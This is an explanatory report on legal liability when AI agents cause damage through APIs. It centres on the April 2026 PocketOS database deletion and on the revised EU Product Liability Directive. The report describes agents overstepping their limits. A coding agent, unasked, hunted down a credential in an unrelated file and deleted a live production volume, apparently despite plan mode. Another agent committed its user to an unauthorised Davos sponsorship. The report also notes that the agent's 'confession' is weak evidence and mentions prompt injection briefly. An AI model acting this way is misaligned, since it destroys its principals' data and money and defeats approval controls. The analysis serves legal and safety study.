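# Liability between model providers, agent deployers and tool operators when AI agents cause damage

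## Who is involved when an agent acts through an API

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to plan a task and carry it out with little supervision. Agents do much of their work through APIs (application programming interfaces), which let one program send another instructions, such as to delete a file, send a payment or change a booking. The API often belongs to one company, the agent software to a second and the model to a third. When an instruction causes damage, as when a coding agent deleted the database of the software firm PocketOS in April 2026, each company can blame the others and the business that deployed the agent.

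*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) found no legal regime that divides responsibility among model providers, agent deployers and tool operators. Claimants seeking compensation therefore rely mostly on the general law of product liability, negligence and contract.

### The path of a request

In a hypothetical case, a wedding-planning firm keeps its files in an online storage account. The office manager instructs the firm's AI agent to tidy up the account and remove what the firm no longer needs from last year.

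The firm is the deployer, the business or person that puts the agent to work under its own authority. It is also the agent's principal, meaning the one on whose behalf the agent acts. The manager is the user, who gives the instruction; a private person with an agent of their own is both deployer and user. The agent builder is the company that wrapped a model in software able to plan and call tools. The model provider trained and supplies the model. The storage company, whose API will carry out the order, is the tool operator. The request then travels like this:

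1. The agent software sends the manager's sentence to the model, along with a list of available tools and the format each one expects.
2. The model returns a proposed call: the name of a tool, "delete folder", and the name of a folder, "clients-2025".
3. The agent software runs the call, asks the manager to confirm it or drops it, depending on its settings. If it goes ahead, it attaches a token, a digital credential, and sends the call to the storage company's API.
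4. The API checks that the token is valid and that it allows deletion. It does, so the API deletes the folder and reports success.
5. The agent software passes the report back to the model, which proposes another call or writes a closing message to the manager.

The folder was named for the year in which the clients signed up. It held the plans for weddings that had not happened yet.

The split between steps 2 and 3 matters for liability because the model itself deletes nothing. Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models, *How tool use works*, describes the model's output as a structured request that the customer's code then executes. The model receives a description of the tool and the result of the call, but not the code behind the tool. If the description omits that deletion is permanent, the model has no direct access to that information. For web search and a few other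 tools, however, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers, which makes it both model provider and tool operator. A model provider that sells a finished agent is also an agent builder.

An API accepts whoever presents a valid token. The token's scope is the set of actions it allows, for example reading files but not deleting them. Some tokens give access to the whole account. The firm might have created its token on the storage company's website and pasted it into the agent's settings, or it might have used OAuth, a standard for delegated access. Under OAuth, the account holder logs in with the tool operator, sees which permissions the agent software is requesting and approves them. The operator then issues a token limited to those permissions. The agent software never receives the password.

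Many agents reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting AI applications to outside systems. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The agent application, called the "host", manages connections, consent and user authorisation, while a "server" offers the tools. The tool operator cannot see most of what the host does.

Text other than the manager's instruction can also steer the agent. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file, and the model treats them as if they came from its user.

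### What each party can see and stop

| Party | What it can see | How it could prevent the deletion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | The instruction, the tool descriptions, the proposed call and the reported result, if the model runs on its servers | Train the model to ask before destructive steps |
| Agent builder | The same material, if the traffic passes through its systems | Build in a confirmation step, or leave the delete tool out |
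| Deployer | Its own purpose, and whatever the agent displays or logs | Issue a narrower token, keep separate backups |
| User | The instruction and the agent's messages | Give a clearer instruction, refuse a confirmation |
| Tool operator | The token, the call and its details, perhaps the name of the agent software | Refuse, delay, or ask the account holder to confirm |

The last row is difficult because the operator may not know what the principal asked for. A sample request in MCP Directory's *MCP 2026-07-28*, a guide to the protocol's latest version, shows a token, a method ("call a tool") and the name of the tool, but not the principal's instructions. The storage company usually sees the same valid token and order to delete "clients-2025" whether the manager wanted that folder deleted or the model misread its name.

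The July 2026 version does little to change this. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes every request self-contained, so an operator that wants to relate a call to earlier ones must track them itself. Under the list of changes in the Model Context Protocol (2026), client software "SHOULD" identify itself on each request. This is a strong recommendation but not a requirement, and a program's name is not evidence of what its user wanted.

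Mark Burgess, a theorist of distributed systems, uses this kind of step-by-step account to assign responsibility. His paper *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that whoever receives a request or a reply is responsible for acting on it, because the receiver could have declined. The model need not answer the prompt, and the agent software need not run what the model proposes. Burgess places ultimate responsibility on the agent's owner, but the same principle applies to the tool operator, which receives the final request and, as he himself writes, is responsible for allowing access. He shifts most of the risk back to the agent's side by citing terms and conditions under which customers use a tool at their own risk. This argument relies on contract, so it has no obvious force against someone who never accepted the terms.

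Being able to refuse is also of limited use to a party that doesn't know it has a reason to. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, examine what each party knows. (They call the agent builder the "deployer" and the deployer the "user".) The model's developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while the business using the agent knows the use but may not know the weaknesses. Some risks arise only when the parts interact, so nobody knows of them beforehand. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also argues that model providers cannot fully anticipate what happens once someone else has chosen the tools and the setting. Reed and colleagues conclude that placing the whole burden on one party would make it answer for things outside its knowledge and control. They are writing about regulation, but the same problem arises with liability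 for damages.

The tool operator knows little about the instruction, but it often knows better than anyone else in the chain what the call will do: whether deletion is permanent, whether backups go with the folder, how many files are inside. It also has the last chance to stop the call. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) are optimistic because of that last chance. They point out that an agent told to buy blueberries cannot buy them unless the shop's systems accept the order, and they think APIs can restrain software more reliably than the threat of penalties restrains people. This seems right, but it depends on the API distinguishing harmless calls from destructive ones. If one token permits both, the check in step 4 lets both through.

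### Why nobody can sue the agent

A defendant must be a legal person, either a human being or an organisation such as a company, so software cannot be one. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, started from this premise in its statement on AI harms of 7 July 2026. According to Freshfields' summary, the Taskforce reasoned that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be liable, so responsibility has to fall on others.

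The word "agent" can mislead here because the law has long had rules for human agents. Legal agency requires the consent of both sides, and Desai and Riedl point out that software cannot consent. Software also does not fear the penalties that the law uses to discipline disloyal human agents. The deployer can still be liable for what the software does. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, and the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives". A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* predicts that Indian courts will also treat an agent as its deployer's instrument.

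Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws against AI personhood, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). A bill in Ohio would go further and prohibit AI systems from "bearing liability", according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). The sponsor of a similar bill in Oklahoma said he wanted to prevent companies from shifting blame for accidents "onto the AI".

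That worry has an economic basis. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) carries the abstract of a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, who treats personhood as a grant of limited liability. Creating an AI entity costs almost nothing, so an owner could spread its business over many entities, each with hardly any money to pay a judgment. Many of them would also run on the same model, so a single defect could cause harm through all of them at once, which is when pooling risk works worst.

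### Who suffers the loss, and what they must prove

Three kinds of victim can come out of the deleted folder. The first is the deployer, which loses its plans and pays staff to rebuild them. It normally has contracts with the agent builder and the storage company, and those contracts may limit what it can claim. The second is the deployer's customers, the couples whose weddings fall into disorder. They have a contract with the planning firm and probably with nobody else in the chain. The third is a stranger, say a photographer who had put her only copies of some pictures into the folder at a couple's request. She has no contract with the firm, the builder, the storage company or the model provider. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* notes that where no contract exists, the tort of negligence often determines who is liable. (A tort is a civil wrong for which the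 victim can claim compensation without a contract.)

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care by someone who owed the victim a duty of care. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability for agents, stresses that the harm must have been foreseeable and that the victim generally has to prove the carelessness. The photographer might argue that the firm should not have given its agent a token with permission to delete, or that the builder should have required a confirmation. To succeed against the storage company, she would first have to show that it owed her a duty of care.

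Strict liability does not depend on carelessness. Its main form here is product liability, under which the victim must still prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people were entitled to expect. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) explains that US law distinguishes defects of design, manufacture and warning. It adds that US courts sometimes judge a design by comparing it with the available alternatives, which makes the test close to one of negligence.

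Under either rule, the victim must show that the carelessness or the defect caused the loss. This can be hard with agents, because a single deletion may have required a vague instruction, a bad inference by the model, a missing confirmation and an overly broad access token together. Each party can then argue that the others' contributions were decisive.

Liability also depends on the type of loss. Many legal systems restrict negligence claims for pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. A florist who loses an order because the plans vanished has suffered this kind of loss. The photographer's claim depends on whether the law treats her lost files as damaged property, and legal systems differ on this. Agents that cause damage through APIs mostly do so by destroying data or moving money, so these restrictions could defeat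 a large share of claims before anyone examines who was at fault.

### Paying the victim and dividing the bill

Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover her full loss from any one liable party, and the liable parties then divide the loss among themselves. Suppose the photographer lost €50,000, and a court holds the planning firm 50% responsible, the agent builder 30% and the storage company 20%. If their liability is joint and several, she can collect the full €50,000 from the storage company alone. The storage company then has recourse against the others, meaning it can claim €25,000 from the planning firm and €15,000 from the agent builder. If the planning firm is bankrupt, the solvent companies bear its €25,000 share, not the photographer. In many US states, for many claims, each party owes only its own share, so she would bear that shortfall herself.

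Contracts matter mainly in the second stage. The builder and the firm can agree that the firm will bear losses from deleted data, but their agreement cannot take away the photographer's claim. Gabison and Xian cite two ideas from economics for dividing the loss. One is to place it on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply, and the other is to make the legal rights clear and let the parties bargain. In its brief, Interface is sceptical of how this bargaining works in practice, since deployers often carry an unfair share of the burden when the companies above them have more negotiating power.

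*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a more specific division. The agent's provider would be liable for "out-of-scope execution", the platform for negligence in basic authentication or interface security, and the account holder for knowingly misusing the agent or overriding required warnings. The wedding folder case does not fit neatly into any of these categories. The token permitted the deletion, but the manager did not intend it, so whether it counts as out-of-scope execution depends on whether a court defines the scope by the token or by what the manager meant.

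Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, recounts a real case with the same gap. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at Davos in 2026. Overnight, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman had authorised the outreach but not the purchase. He could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao proposes that courts read the log of the interaction to find where the agent departed from its task. The Swiss businessman on the other side of the negotiation had no such log, and the storage company in the wedding case would not have one either.

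## The PocketOS database deletion of April 2026

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database. Railway, a cloud hosting company, hosted the database. Anthropic was the model provider, Cursor the agent builder, PocketOS the deployer and Railway the tool operator.

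Most of the public facts come from PocketOS and Railway, which both have something to defend. The day after the deletion, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed Cursor and Railway in a long post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Three days later, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gave Railway's side.

### How the data disappeared

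The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the software that customers do not use, when it ran into a credential mismatch, meaning its login details did not match what the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which Railway keeps a customer's data. It looked for a Railway token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent Railway's API a single request to delete the volume. The volume held production data, which paying customers were using. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

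The deletion happened on Friday, 24 April 2026. Crane wrote of a "Friday afternoon" and called 23 April the day before the incident, and the AI Incident Database also uses the 24th. Some accounts put it on 25 April, including Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), which gives "Friday, April 25, 2026", although that day was a Saturday.

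Crane said PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains for its services. He said Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete volumes, and that every Railway token in effect gave full access. Abdelwahab disputes that every token did so. Railway offered tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, as well as OAuth for outside apps, and PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

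A writer for The Daily WTF, a site about software disasters, tried creating a token and found that both sides were partly right. A customer could limit a token to one environment of one project, but the token could do anything within that environment. A project token for changing production web addresses could therefore also delete production data.

Deleting the volume also appeared to delete its backups. Railway warned in its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", which Crane took to mean that Railway stored them inside the volume. But Abdelwahab says the old API route deleted the volume in a way that made its backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. Crane restored from PocketOS's most recent separate copy, which was three months old.

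Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer had set up its own backups. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. It recovered the data on Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the recovery took 30 minutes once Cooper was involved. Crane had tagged Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion and quoted a reply from him, so it is unclear why Cooper was not involved earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) indicates that the recovery was apparently complete.

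### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The reply quoted an instruction never to guess, said the agent had guessed, and listed other rules it had broken. Crane presented the reply as the agent "on the record, in writing", and Live Science took the headline *'I violated every principle I was given'* from it.

The answer is weak evidence of why the agent acted. A language model answers such a question by producing a plausible continuation of the conversation, and this conversation already contained the rules and the deletion. The Daily WTF remarks that the right question would also get the agent to confess to a crime it didn't commit. Some commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, replied that people also invent reasons for what they have done, which may be true but doesn't make the agent's account more reliable.

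The rule the agent quoted in its answer forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" that the user has not requested. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the rule did not literally cover the deletion. A broader rule may have existed, since Crane says the rules the agent cited were consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own. A log of the agent's commands, with any reasoning the model wrote before the deletion, would be much better evidence than the agent's answer.

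Such a log could also show whether one of Cursor's safeguards failed. A comment on Hacker News quotes Crane saying on X that the agent "wasn't autonomous" and was in plan mode. Cursor advertises that in this mode the agent can only read until the user approves a plan. If Crane is right, that control did not work. One commenter thought he must be exaggerating, but Crane's post also cites a Cursor employee who in December 2025 acknowledged "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement", after an agent kept running commands against a user's explicit order.

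The Daily WTF defends Cursor on the ground that its documentation was clear about the limits of its safeguards. For outside tools connected through MCP, Cursor asks the user to approve every action unless the user has put the tool on a list of exceptions. This defence doesn't quite fit the facts, because the agent did not use MCP. It ran curl, a standard program for sending web requests, from the command line. The relevant setting was whether Cursor would run such a command without asking, and Crane's post does not say how he had configured it.

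### The complaint against Railway and its defence

Crane thought Railway's failures were arguably worse than Cursor's because they affected every customer with production data on the platform. One request with a valid token could destroy a business's data at once, without confirmation or a check on whether the data was in use. He also objected that Railway had advertised its MCP server to users of coding agents the day before the incident, although it relied, he said, on the same unrestricted tokens.

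Railway's first defence is that the request was valid. Abdelwahab writes that the API honoured it as it would have honoured a command from a person or an automated script. Customers' scripts depend on the API working this way. The request that both sides published contains a token, the operation name and the volume ID, so it gave Railway no sign that Crane did not want the deletion.

PocketOS had created a token with access to its whole account and left it in a file that the agent could read. It had also relied on backups that, according to Railway's documentation, would be deleted with the volume. The Daily WTF criticises Railway for deleting backups along with the volume, but compares the API to a table saw, which is dangerous but safe when used correctly. The article's writer had seen few cloud providers that ask for confirmation in their APIs.

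Several commenters on Hacker News doubted that a confirmation step would have helped. They expected that an agent that had gone looking for a token would have answered "yes", or made a second call if the API required two. Crane argued in the same discussion that all destructive actions should need a human. Another commenter replied that Railway might as well remove those functions from the API, since nobody could then automate them.

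Railway can also point out that the agent bypassed the MCP server it had built for agents. The server issues short-lived tokens, lets the user choose which projects to open to the agent and offers a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, so Abdelwahab goes too far when he says that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue", but the server does not leave a powerful token in a file.

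These are good answers to the demand for a confirmation step, unless the confirmation reaches a human by another channel, such as email. They are much weaker as a defense of having no undo. Railway's dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours, so the company knew that people delete things by mistake and had a way to reverse it. The API deleted them immediately. Cooper's explanation to ABC News, that the agent had called a "legacy endpoint" without the delay, hardly excuses this difference.

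Other companies also had safeguards against immediate deletion. Hacker News commenters described a setting at Amazon's cloud service that blocks deletion until a separate request turns it off, and one at Google's that keeps backups for some days after a database is deleted. One commenter, writing as a service provider, thought immediate deletion might have been acceptable before AI agents, but another replied that it never was. The Amazon and Google alternatives could count against Railway in a US product liability case if the court accepted that a cloud service is a product.

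### What each company could have done

The costs below are rough estimates.

| Company | Different choice | Effect on the loss | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Train the model to stop when a login fails, and not to use credentials it finds elsewhere | Prevents it, if the training holds every time | More interruptions during harmless tasks |
| Cursor | Enforce approval in code before a command changes an outside service | Prevents it, if the user reads the command | Frequent prompts, which users may switch off |
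| PocketOS | Keep the token where the agent cannot read it | Prevents it | Perhaps an hour of work |
| PocketOS | Copy the database every day to another provider | Cuts the gap in the data from three months to a day | A modest storage bill |
| Railway | Offer a token that can change web addresses and nothing else | Prevents it, if the customer picks that token | A redesign of its permissions |
| Railway | Extend the 48-hour delay to the API | Lets the customer undo the deletion the same day | Two days' storage for each deleted volume |
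| Railway | Require a second API call as confirmation | Probably none | Changes to customers' scripts |

Anthropic's row is the least certain. Crane had paid for what he called the company's flagship model and had added his own safety rules, but the agent still deleted the volume. Better training would lower the odds of such a deletion, but Anthropic could not know that PocketOS had left a powerful token on the machine.

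Keeping credentials away from an agent can be difficult. One programmer on Hacker News had confined Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to selected folders, then asked it to find its own API key. Within a couple of minutes, it found the key in a folder that it apparently needed in order to run. PocketOS had an easier task, because its agent did not need the Railway token. Limiting the token to staging might not have prevented the deletion, though. Another commenter inferred from Crane's post that staging and production shared the volume, in which case a staging token could also have deleted it.

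The burden of Railway's deletion delay is the easiest to judge, because Railway later introduced it. An earlier engineering post by Abdelwahab described code for delayed volume deletion, and the company extended the delay to the API within four days of the incident. The delay inconveniences some customers, but this is minor compared with the benefit of being able to recover a business's records. In a later support thread, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon reported that deletions were failing and kept repeating them until Railway explained that volumes stay visible for 48 hours.

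PocketOS could have taken precautions about as easily as Railway, but they would have protected only PocketOS. A delay in Railway's API would protect every customer, including those who never read the documentation, which is a good reason to expect it from Railway. That does not excuse PocketOS for having no recent backup of its own.

### Who lost what

PocketOS was without three months of data from Friday until Sunday. Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and Stripe payment records. Stripe was still billing newer customers who were missing from the restored database, and Crane expected that to take weeks to sort out. The recovery on Sunday presumably shortened this work, though someone would still have had to merge the weekend's changes into the recovered records.

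The rental firms had no part in any of the decisions. When people arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the firms could not look up who they were. Crane described emergency manual work at every firm, but he did not report that any renter went without a car, and his post gives no figure for the losses.

Nearly all of this was lost time and disrupted business, so the restrictions on recovering pure economic loss could block claims for it. The rental firms were PocketOS's customers, so their most direct claim would be against PocketOS. PocketOS would then have to seek compensation from Cursor or Railway, within the limits of its contracts with them. The delay in restoring the data complicates the division of blame. The agent caused the outage, but its length depended partly on how quickly Railway restored a copy it had all along, and neither Cursor nor Anthropic had any control over that.

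### Changes and claims afterwards

Besides adding the 48-hour delay, Railway postponed the deletion of backups. A customer, sungkhum, asked about further protection in the company forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, and a reply confirmed the two-day grace period. Railway now also emails a restoration link when it queues a volume for deletion, which alerts the account holder without blocking any scripts.

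The response on tokens was weaker. Abdelwahab promised only "another look" at how customers choose their access level. He also promoted Guardrails, a feature that lets administrators forbid certain actions. At the time, its two policies restricted public web addresses and public network connections, so neither would have stopped the deletion.

Tokens with narrow permissions also limit the damage when credentials leak. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an unrelated attack on Railway in October, in which an intruder decrypted stored customer settings from up to 1.85% of workspaces, about 100,000. Such settings often include passwords and tokens.

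Railway also encouraged customers to use its own AI assistant, and says that this assistant submits destructive operations for review. An anonymous Hacker News commenter reported that the assistant, when told to enlarge a volume, wiped a database and moved it from Europe to the United States. If the report is accurate, Railway both built the agent and operated the tool, so it could not have blamed a customer's agent.

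Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic in the days after the PocketOS deletion. ABC News and Live Science had both asked Anthropic for comment. The new guardrails were Railway's, though Leib attributes them to Cursor. SpaceX had acquired Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, by August, according to Vaughan-Nichols (2026) in *OpenAI Cuts Off Cursor’s Model Access After SpaceX Acquisition*.

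Crane wrote in his first post that PocketOS had contacted lawyers. After the data was recovered, he wrote that he had "always LOVED" Railway's service and wanted to help improve it, and Cooper said the two were working together. News coverage from that week mentions no lawsuit. The recovery reduced what PocketOS could have claimed for to mainly the disrupted weekend and the cost of the repairs.

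## The revised EU Product Liability Directive

A 1985 European directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, but lawyers long disputed whether it covered software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces it and settles the dispute by including software in its definition of a product. The new directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

EU member states must pass laws to implement the directive, and in most respects those laws can't be stricter or more lenient than its text. The directive's articles are binding, while its recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles, only help with interpretation. Most of the detail about software and connected services is in the recitals, so courts have some room to disagree about how the directive applies to agents.

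### Which losses count

Only natural persons, meaning human beings, can claim under Article 5. Article 6 limits them to these kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and anything that serves only professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data, except data in professional use

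A claimant can also recover the financial consequences of such damage, such as income lost after an injury or the bill for restoring deleted files. Pure economic loss alone gives no claim, so Sebastian Heyneman could not have used this directive to recover what his agent's Davos deal cost him. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) discusses this gap alongside a warning from JPMorgan Chase on 13 October that customers who give an agent their credentials will bear the losses.

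The directive restricts compensation for data more than for physical property. It covers damage to a laptop used for both work and family life, but not the loss of a file used for both, because lawmakers feared too many lawsuits.

PocketOS therefore could not have claimed compensation under the directive, even if it had already applied in April 2026. PocketOS is a company, its database served a business, and a weekend of disruption is pure economic loss. The rental firms could not have claimed either, and even a firm with a single owner would have been excluded because its bookings were professional data. The photographer in the earlier wedding folder example is a natural person, but she probably kept the pictures for her work, which would also rule out her claim.

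Under recital 20, deletion of data is not automatically a material loss if the victim has a backup or a company restores the data at no cost.

### Software and its manufacturers

Under Recital 13, software is a product because it can cause damage when it runs. This applies however the software is supplied, whether on a device, through the cloud or as a subscription service. An agent that runs on the builder's servers is therefore a product, just like one that the user downloads.

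Information is not a product, however. If a chatbot advises someone to turn off the heating in winter and a pipe freezes, its maker can argue that information caused the harm. That argument is much weaker when an agent itself turns off the heating.

The manufacturer is whoever develops or produces the product, including for its own use. A company is also a manufacturer if it has someone else make the product or puts its own name on it. The agent builder clearly qualifies, and so does a shop that sells another company's agent under its own brand.

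Recital 13 names providers of AI systems but not of models. A court would probably still treat a model as software and as a component of the agent, because the provider usually runs the model as a service and the agent acts on its output. This would probably hold even if the provider argued that a model is only a file of numbers, and therefore information.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a free connector for a storage service is not liable for its defects, but a company that builds the connector into a commercial agent is.

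Offering software at no charge doesn't guarantee the exemption. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026), who builds software for his own small business in Austria, doubts that the exemption covers a free tool on a company's website. He is probably right, since recital 26 extends the directive to products that businesses give away.

### When an API is part of the agent

A manufacturer is liable for defective components as well as for its own work, provided that they joined the product within its control. If an API is a component of the agent, the agent builder is liable for the API's defects. The tool operator can also become liable as the component's manufacturer. Article 4 contains the relevant definitions:

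- A component is "any item, whether tangible or intangible, raw material or related service", if it is "integrated into, or inter-connected with, a product".
- A related service is a digital service with that same link to a product, where "its absence would prevent the product from performing" at least one function.
- Manufacturer's control exists where the manufacturer carries out, "authorises or consents to" the "integration, inter-connection or supply of a component, including software updates or upgrades". The same applies to modifications of the product. Control also exists where the manufacturer has "the ability to supply software updates or upgrades", directly or through someone else.

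No court has applied these definitions to an agent. The first difficulty is whether an API is software or a service. The directive does not cover services as such, but it covers software that a company supplies as a service. A storage API that deletes files automatically looks like software, which would make the storage company a manufacturer in its own right. An API that sends a courier looks more like a way to order a service. The directive can still cover that kind of digital service if it is a related service, like the live traffic data in a car's navigation system.

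The second difficulty is control. Suppose the agent builder ships a tool with the agent, advertises that the agent can manage the user's heating, and writes the connection to a heating company's API. Because the builder has carried out the interconnection and the agent cannot perform an advertised function without the API, the API is both a component and a related service, and the builder is liable for its defects.

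A builder could turn a public API into a component of its agent without asking the API's operator, because the definition of control depends on the consent of the product's manufacturer, not the component's. The heating company, for example, might never have heard of the agent. Even then, the operator is liable only if its API was defective and made the agent defective.

The builder is in a better position if the user connects the tool. Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it. An empty field where the user can enter the address of any MCP server only makes a connection technically possible. A catalogue inside the agent is a harder case, especially if the builder reviews each tool and offers a button to connect it. Recital 18 also treats a component as within the manufacturer's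 control if the manufacturer presents it as part of the product, and a court could find that the builder presents the tools in its catalogue as part of the agent.

An agent can also find a tool without anyone choosing it, as the PocketOS agent did with Railway's API. Cursor had not arranged that connection, and no function of its product depended on Railway, so the API was not a related service. It was probably not a component within Cursor's control either.

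A sensible reading of the directive is that the power to update an agent keeps the agent itself within its builder's control, while an outside component comes within that control only if the builder consents to it. The text partly supports a broader reading, because Cursor can update its agent and the ability to supply updates is one form of manufacturer's control. But the broader reading would put every service that touched an updatable product within its maker's control, and the limits in recital 18 would then mean almost nothing for software.

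This spares the builder liability for defects in the API, but the agent's search for a credential may itself be a defect. Under Recital 32, manufacturers that design a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. The tool operator remains liable for its own software if that software is a defective product.

### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Poor quality alone, such as clumsy code from a coding agent, does not make a product defective, but an agent that erases the user's disk may be defective.

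The court has to consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. Recital 31 gives the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. A user who approves an agent's fortieth request of the day without reading it seems comparable. Warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice under the chat window that the agent may make mistakes would be a poor defence.

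Article 7 also requires the court to consider how other products are likely to affect the one alleged to be defective, including through interconnection. An agent builder can foresee that some APIs delete files immediately, and a storage company can foresee that agents will call its API, especially if it advertises to people who use agents. This may be the directive's most important rule for tool operators, because it applies to the storage company's own product even when the API is not a component of any agent.

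If a manufacturer keeps control of its product after release, the court also judges defectiveness as of the moment the product left that control. A hosted API stays under the operator's control, so the operator probably cannot rely on what people expected at launch. Immediate deletion could therefore become a defect once agents make many of the calls, even if it was acceptable before. An operator could repeat Railway's defence that the request was valid, but that would again not explain why there was no undo.

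A later improvement does not prove that the earlier version was defective. In a consumer case against a company like Railway, the claimant could not win just by showing that, after the accident, the company began delaying deletions by 48 hours. Her case would be stronger if she showed that the dashboard already had this delay when the API deleted her files.

A product's ability to keep learning and safety requirements on cybersecurity, such as those in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, are also relevant to whether it is defective. An agent may be defective because it is vulnerable to prompt injection. The attacker's part in the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. Software sold to prevent damage, such as a filter that should block destructive commands, can be defective because it fails to prevent that damage.

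If an agent works well 99,999 times and then deletes the wrong folder, courts could judge the single deletion or ask whether the overall rate of such errors is acceptable. The directive's wording allows either approach, and it is still unclear which one courts will take. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, likewise expects that courts will have to establish when software errors justify compensation.

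### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant must still prove defect, damage and causation, but much of the evidence about an agent is in logs she has never seen. Article 9 lets her ask the court to order the defendant to disclose evidence once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible. To comply, the defendant may have to compile material and present it in a form she can understand. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.

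The defendant can ask for evidence too. An agent builder would probably want the claimant's instructions, her settings and any confirmations that she approved.

This right of disclosure applies only between the parties to the case, and national law governs evidence from anyone else. If a consumer sues only the storage company, she cannot use Article 9 to obtain the agent builder's log, so she has a practical reason to sue both.

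The court must presume that a product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctions in foreseeable use. Some breaches of the AI Act may meet the second condition. Recital 46 gives an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. An agent that deletes photos when the user asks it to rotate them comes close to an obvious malfunction, but an agent that deletes them when asked to free up space does not.

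Under Article 10, the court presumes causation if the claimant has established a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect. In complex cases where proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a possible source of this difficulty, which the claimant can establish without explaining how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

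Businesses are worried about how broadly courts will apply the presumptions. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the European Commission for guidance on them. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that the Finnish and Swedish proposals used less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". That wording could help claimants in those countries, unless courts decide it departs too far from the directive.

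### Defences

Manufacturers can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. Article 11 removes that defence where the defect comes from software, an update or a related service within the manufacturer's control, or from the manufacturer's failure to supply an update necessary for safety. The builder of a hosted agent therefore cannot escape liability by showing that one of its own later updates introduced the fault.

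A manufacturer can also argue in its defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. This is judged by the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was within the manufacturer's control, not by what the manufacturer itself knew. After the publicity about PocketOS, an agent builder could hardly argue that the risk of unwanted deletion was undiscoverable. Member states can drop this defence under certain conditions. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products.

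A model provider is not liable as a component maker if the agent's defect is attributable to the agent's design or to the builder's instructions. It could argue, for example, that the builder gave the model a delete tool with no confirmation step. This defence should succeed if the model proposed the deletion based on a reasonable reading of a vague request, but not if the request was clear and the model ignored it.

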